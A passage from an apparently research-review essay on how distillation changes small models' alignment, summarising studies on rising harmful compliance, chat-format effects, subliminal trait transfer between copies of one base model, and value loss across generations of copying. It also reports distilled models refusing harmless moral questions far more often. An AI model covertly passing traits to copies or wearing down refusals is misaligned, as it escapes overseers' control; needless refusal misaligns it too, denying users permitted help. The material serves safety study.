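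### What distillation keeps and loses

Distillation gives a small model some of a larger one's abilities, and it can also change the small model's other behaviour in several directions at once. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared models that learned to reason from a stronger teacher with ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same size. The figures are averages over several models.

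| Behaviour | Instruction-tuned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score on ordinary prompts | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped answers to ordinary prompts | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Correct moral judgements | 59.1% | 52.5% |
| Moral questions refused | 0.5% | 32.0% |
| Personal data leaked after examples of refusing | 22.4% | 5.1% |

Toxicity hardly changed, stereotyping doubled, and privacy improved greatly. On a separate set of harmful requests, the safety score fell from 80% to 20%. The models refused less often when refusal was appropriate and far more often on moral questions they could safely have answered. Because these changes went in different directions, no single score for retained values would describe them.

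The study compared the distilled models with other small models rather than with their teachers, so it can't show how accurately they copied those teachers. If a distilled model stereotypes more, it may have copied a fair teacher poorly or picked up the stereotypes from a biased teacher.

Kini and colleagues suggest using KL divergence from the instruction-tuned model as a warning sign, and the models that diverged most did tend to show the worst damage. The measure is less useful for comparing kinds of damage. One distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters had a divergence of 357 on ordinary toxicity prompts and 27 on ordinary moral questions. Yet the distilled models' average toxicity had barely changed, while their refusals on moral questions had risen about sixtyfold.

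A model can lose its refusals even when its teacher is safety-trained and the examples are harmless. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) took three small models that had already learned to refuse harmful requests and distilled them from larger models of the same family, using a dataset of ordinary instructions. They compared training in the chat format, which has special markers for the user's and the assistant's turns, with training in plain text. They tested all the small models in the chat format.

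Harmful compliance rose more after training in chat format than in plain text. Qwen2.5-3B's harmful compliance rate on HarmBench rose from 17.7% to 30.8% with the chat format, but only to 17.8% with plain text. The chat format also produced better answers to ordinary instructions, however, so developers have a reason to use it.

The researchers varied the teacher's format and the student's format separately to find out whose mattered. The table shows harmful-compliance rates on their tests.

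| Teacher's format | Student's format | Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before distillation) | | 12.2% | 16.0% |
| Plain | Plain | 29.8% | 19.2% |
| Plain | Chat | 13.4% | 18.3% |
| Chat | Plain | 11.4% | 16.9% |
| Chat | Chat | 39.8% | 51.4% |

Budathoki and colleagues found large rises only when teacher and student used the same format. A chat-format student with a plain-text teacher stayed close to where it began. They conclude that the student's format is the main cause, but a match between the two formats explains their figures better. A matching format may make the teacher's answers easier to learn from, so that the student changes more and loses more of its earlier training, though the study didn't test this.

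Refusal can also weaken when no model is being copied. Chat-format training on the dataset's own reference answers raised Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench to 53.2% and Qwen's on HarmBench to 31.9%, both slightly worse than after distillation. Llama's rate on HarmBench, however, was 22.5% after the same training and 39.8% after distillation. For Gemma and Qwen, then, the more likely cause is that any further training in the chat format can weaken refusal, much as compression can, unless the data include something to maintain it.

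### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can also transmit a trait that never appears in the training text. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect and named it subliminal learning. They had a model with a preference for owls write lists of numbers, then trained another copy of the original model on those lists. That copy came to prefer owls too.

The effect depends on teacher and student starting from the same model, or a very similar one. A short calculation shows why. Let θ be the original model's weights, and suppose the teacher's trait comes from a small change Δ to them. For any given text, the change shifts the teacher's output by about JΔ, where J is the matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. A student that also starts at θ takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's.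 Its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. To see whether this is towards the teacher, multiply it by Δ:

Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The result can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change. It moves the student towards that change whenever the trait affects the output, even if the text is about numbers. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind. If the student starts from different weights, its outputs respond differently to each adjustment, and the guarantee no longer holds.

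A person doesn't share starting weights with a language model, so the administrator can't pass traits to a first copy in this way. The first copy could pass them to a second copy built from the same base model.

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a teacher model's altered behavior passes to a model trained on its answers. They weakened the teacher's refusals by shifting its activations, had it answer about 1,000 harmless requests, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the answers. They then sent 100 harmful requests to both models. The table gives the percentage that each model carried out.

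| Strength of the shift | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

The transfer ratio τ is the rise in the student's rate divided by the rise in the teacher's. For Qwen at the strongest setting, it is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 0.61. Qwen's students got steadily worse as the teacher did, while Llama's changed little until the teacher was fairly badly damaged and then got worse quite suddenly. A developer who tested only Llama with a mildly damaged teacher would have concluded there was nothing to worry about.

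Harmless training alone doesn't explain the rise, because students of the undamaged teachers hardly changed. But the answers were ordinary prose rather than lists of numbers, so they may have contained visible hints, such as a more eager tone. König and colleagues also didn't try shifting the teacher's activations in random directions, which would have shown whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect. With only 100 requests, a difference of a few points could easily be chance.

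### Copies of copies

Christiano's plan involves repeated copying, and Yudkowsky's condition was that copies of copies must stay good too. The best-known experiments on repeated copying concern the quality of text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, generated text with it, trained the next model on that text, and repeated this for several generations. Later models predicted real text less well, and unusual content disappeared first. The damage was much smaller when each generation was also trained on some of the original data. Developers now know to keep real data in the mixture, so collapse is a risk of careless copying more than an expected outcome.

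Losing unusual content could matter for values because some important acts are rare. Suppose the administrator reports a colleague's fraud in one decision out of a thousand, and each copy learns from 1,000 decisions by the one before and reproduces the frequencies in them. The chance that the first copy's training data contains no such report is 0.999^1000, or 37%, and a behaviour that vanishes from the data can't come back. After ten generations, the chance that it has vanished is about 84%. With 100,000 decisions per generation, it would almost certainly survive all ten.

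Chains of retelling are a milder kind of repetition, in which one model rewrites a text and another rewrites the result, with no training in between. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez, Kovač and colleagues tracked properties of the text such as toxicity, positivity and length. These often moved towards a typical level instead of changing without limit, and did so more strongly when the instructions gave the models more freedom. Ko and Geiping's debates between copies of one model likewise ended in a region typical of that model.

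Over many generations of copying, it matters a lot whether each copy loses a fixed share or the total loss levels off. If each generation independently loses 2% of what the last one had, 0.98^10 = 82% remains after ten. If the loss levels off, it follows the formula given earlier for persona drift. For example, if each generation adds 2 points of loss and recovers a fifth of the existing loss, the total settles at 10 points. If it recovers only a thirtieth, the total settles at 60.

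| Generations | Independent 2% losses | Settles at 90% | Settles at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 10 | 82% | 91% | 83% |
| 50 | 36% | 90% | 51% |
| 100 | 13% | 90% | 42% |

After one generation, all three cases look the same. After ten, the first and last are still only a point apart. A developer who measures the loss in a single round of copying can't tell which case applies.

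König and colleagues measured only one round of distillation, and they say it is an open question whether the effect builds up over several. Nobody seems to have tracked refusals, honesty or conduct under temptation across several generations of models trained on one another's output. The studies of retelling chains come closest, but they measure the tone of texts, which is a poor indicator of what a model would do.

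König's figures allow a rough guess about how far refusal would degrade over repeated copying. Suppose every new student starts from the original Qwen model, takes on 61% of its teacher's extra compliance with harmful requests, and adds two points of its own, as the student of the undamaged teacher did. The extra compliance then settles at 2 / (1 − 0.61), or about five points. This limit depends on the fresh start, which discards any damage the teacher's answers don't pass on. A student trained from the previous student's weights would start with all of the earlier damage, and two more points per generation could keep adding up.
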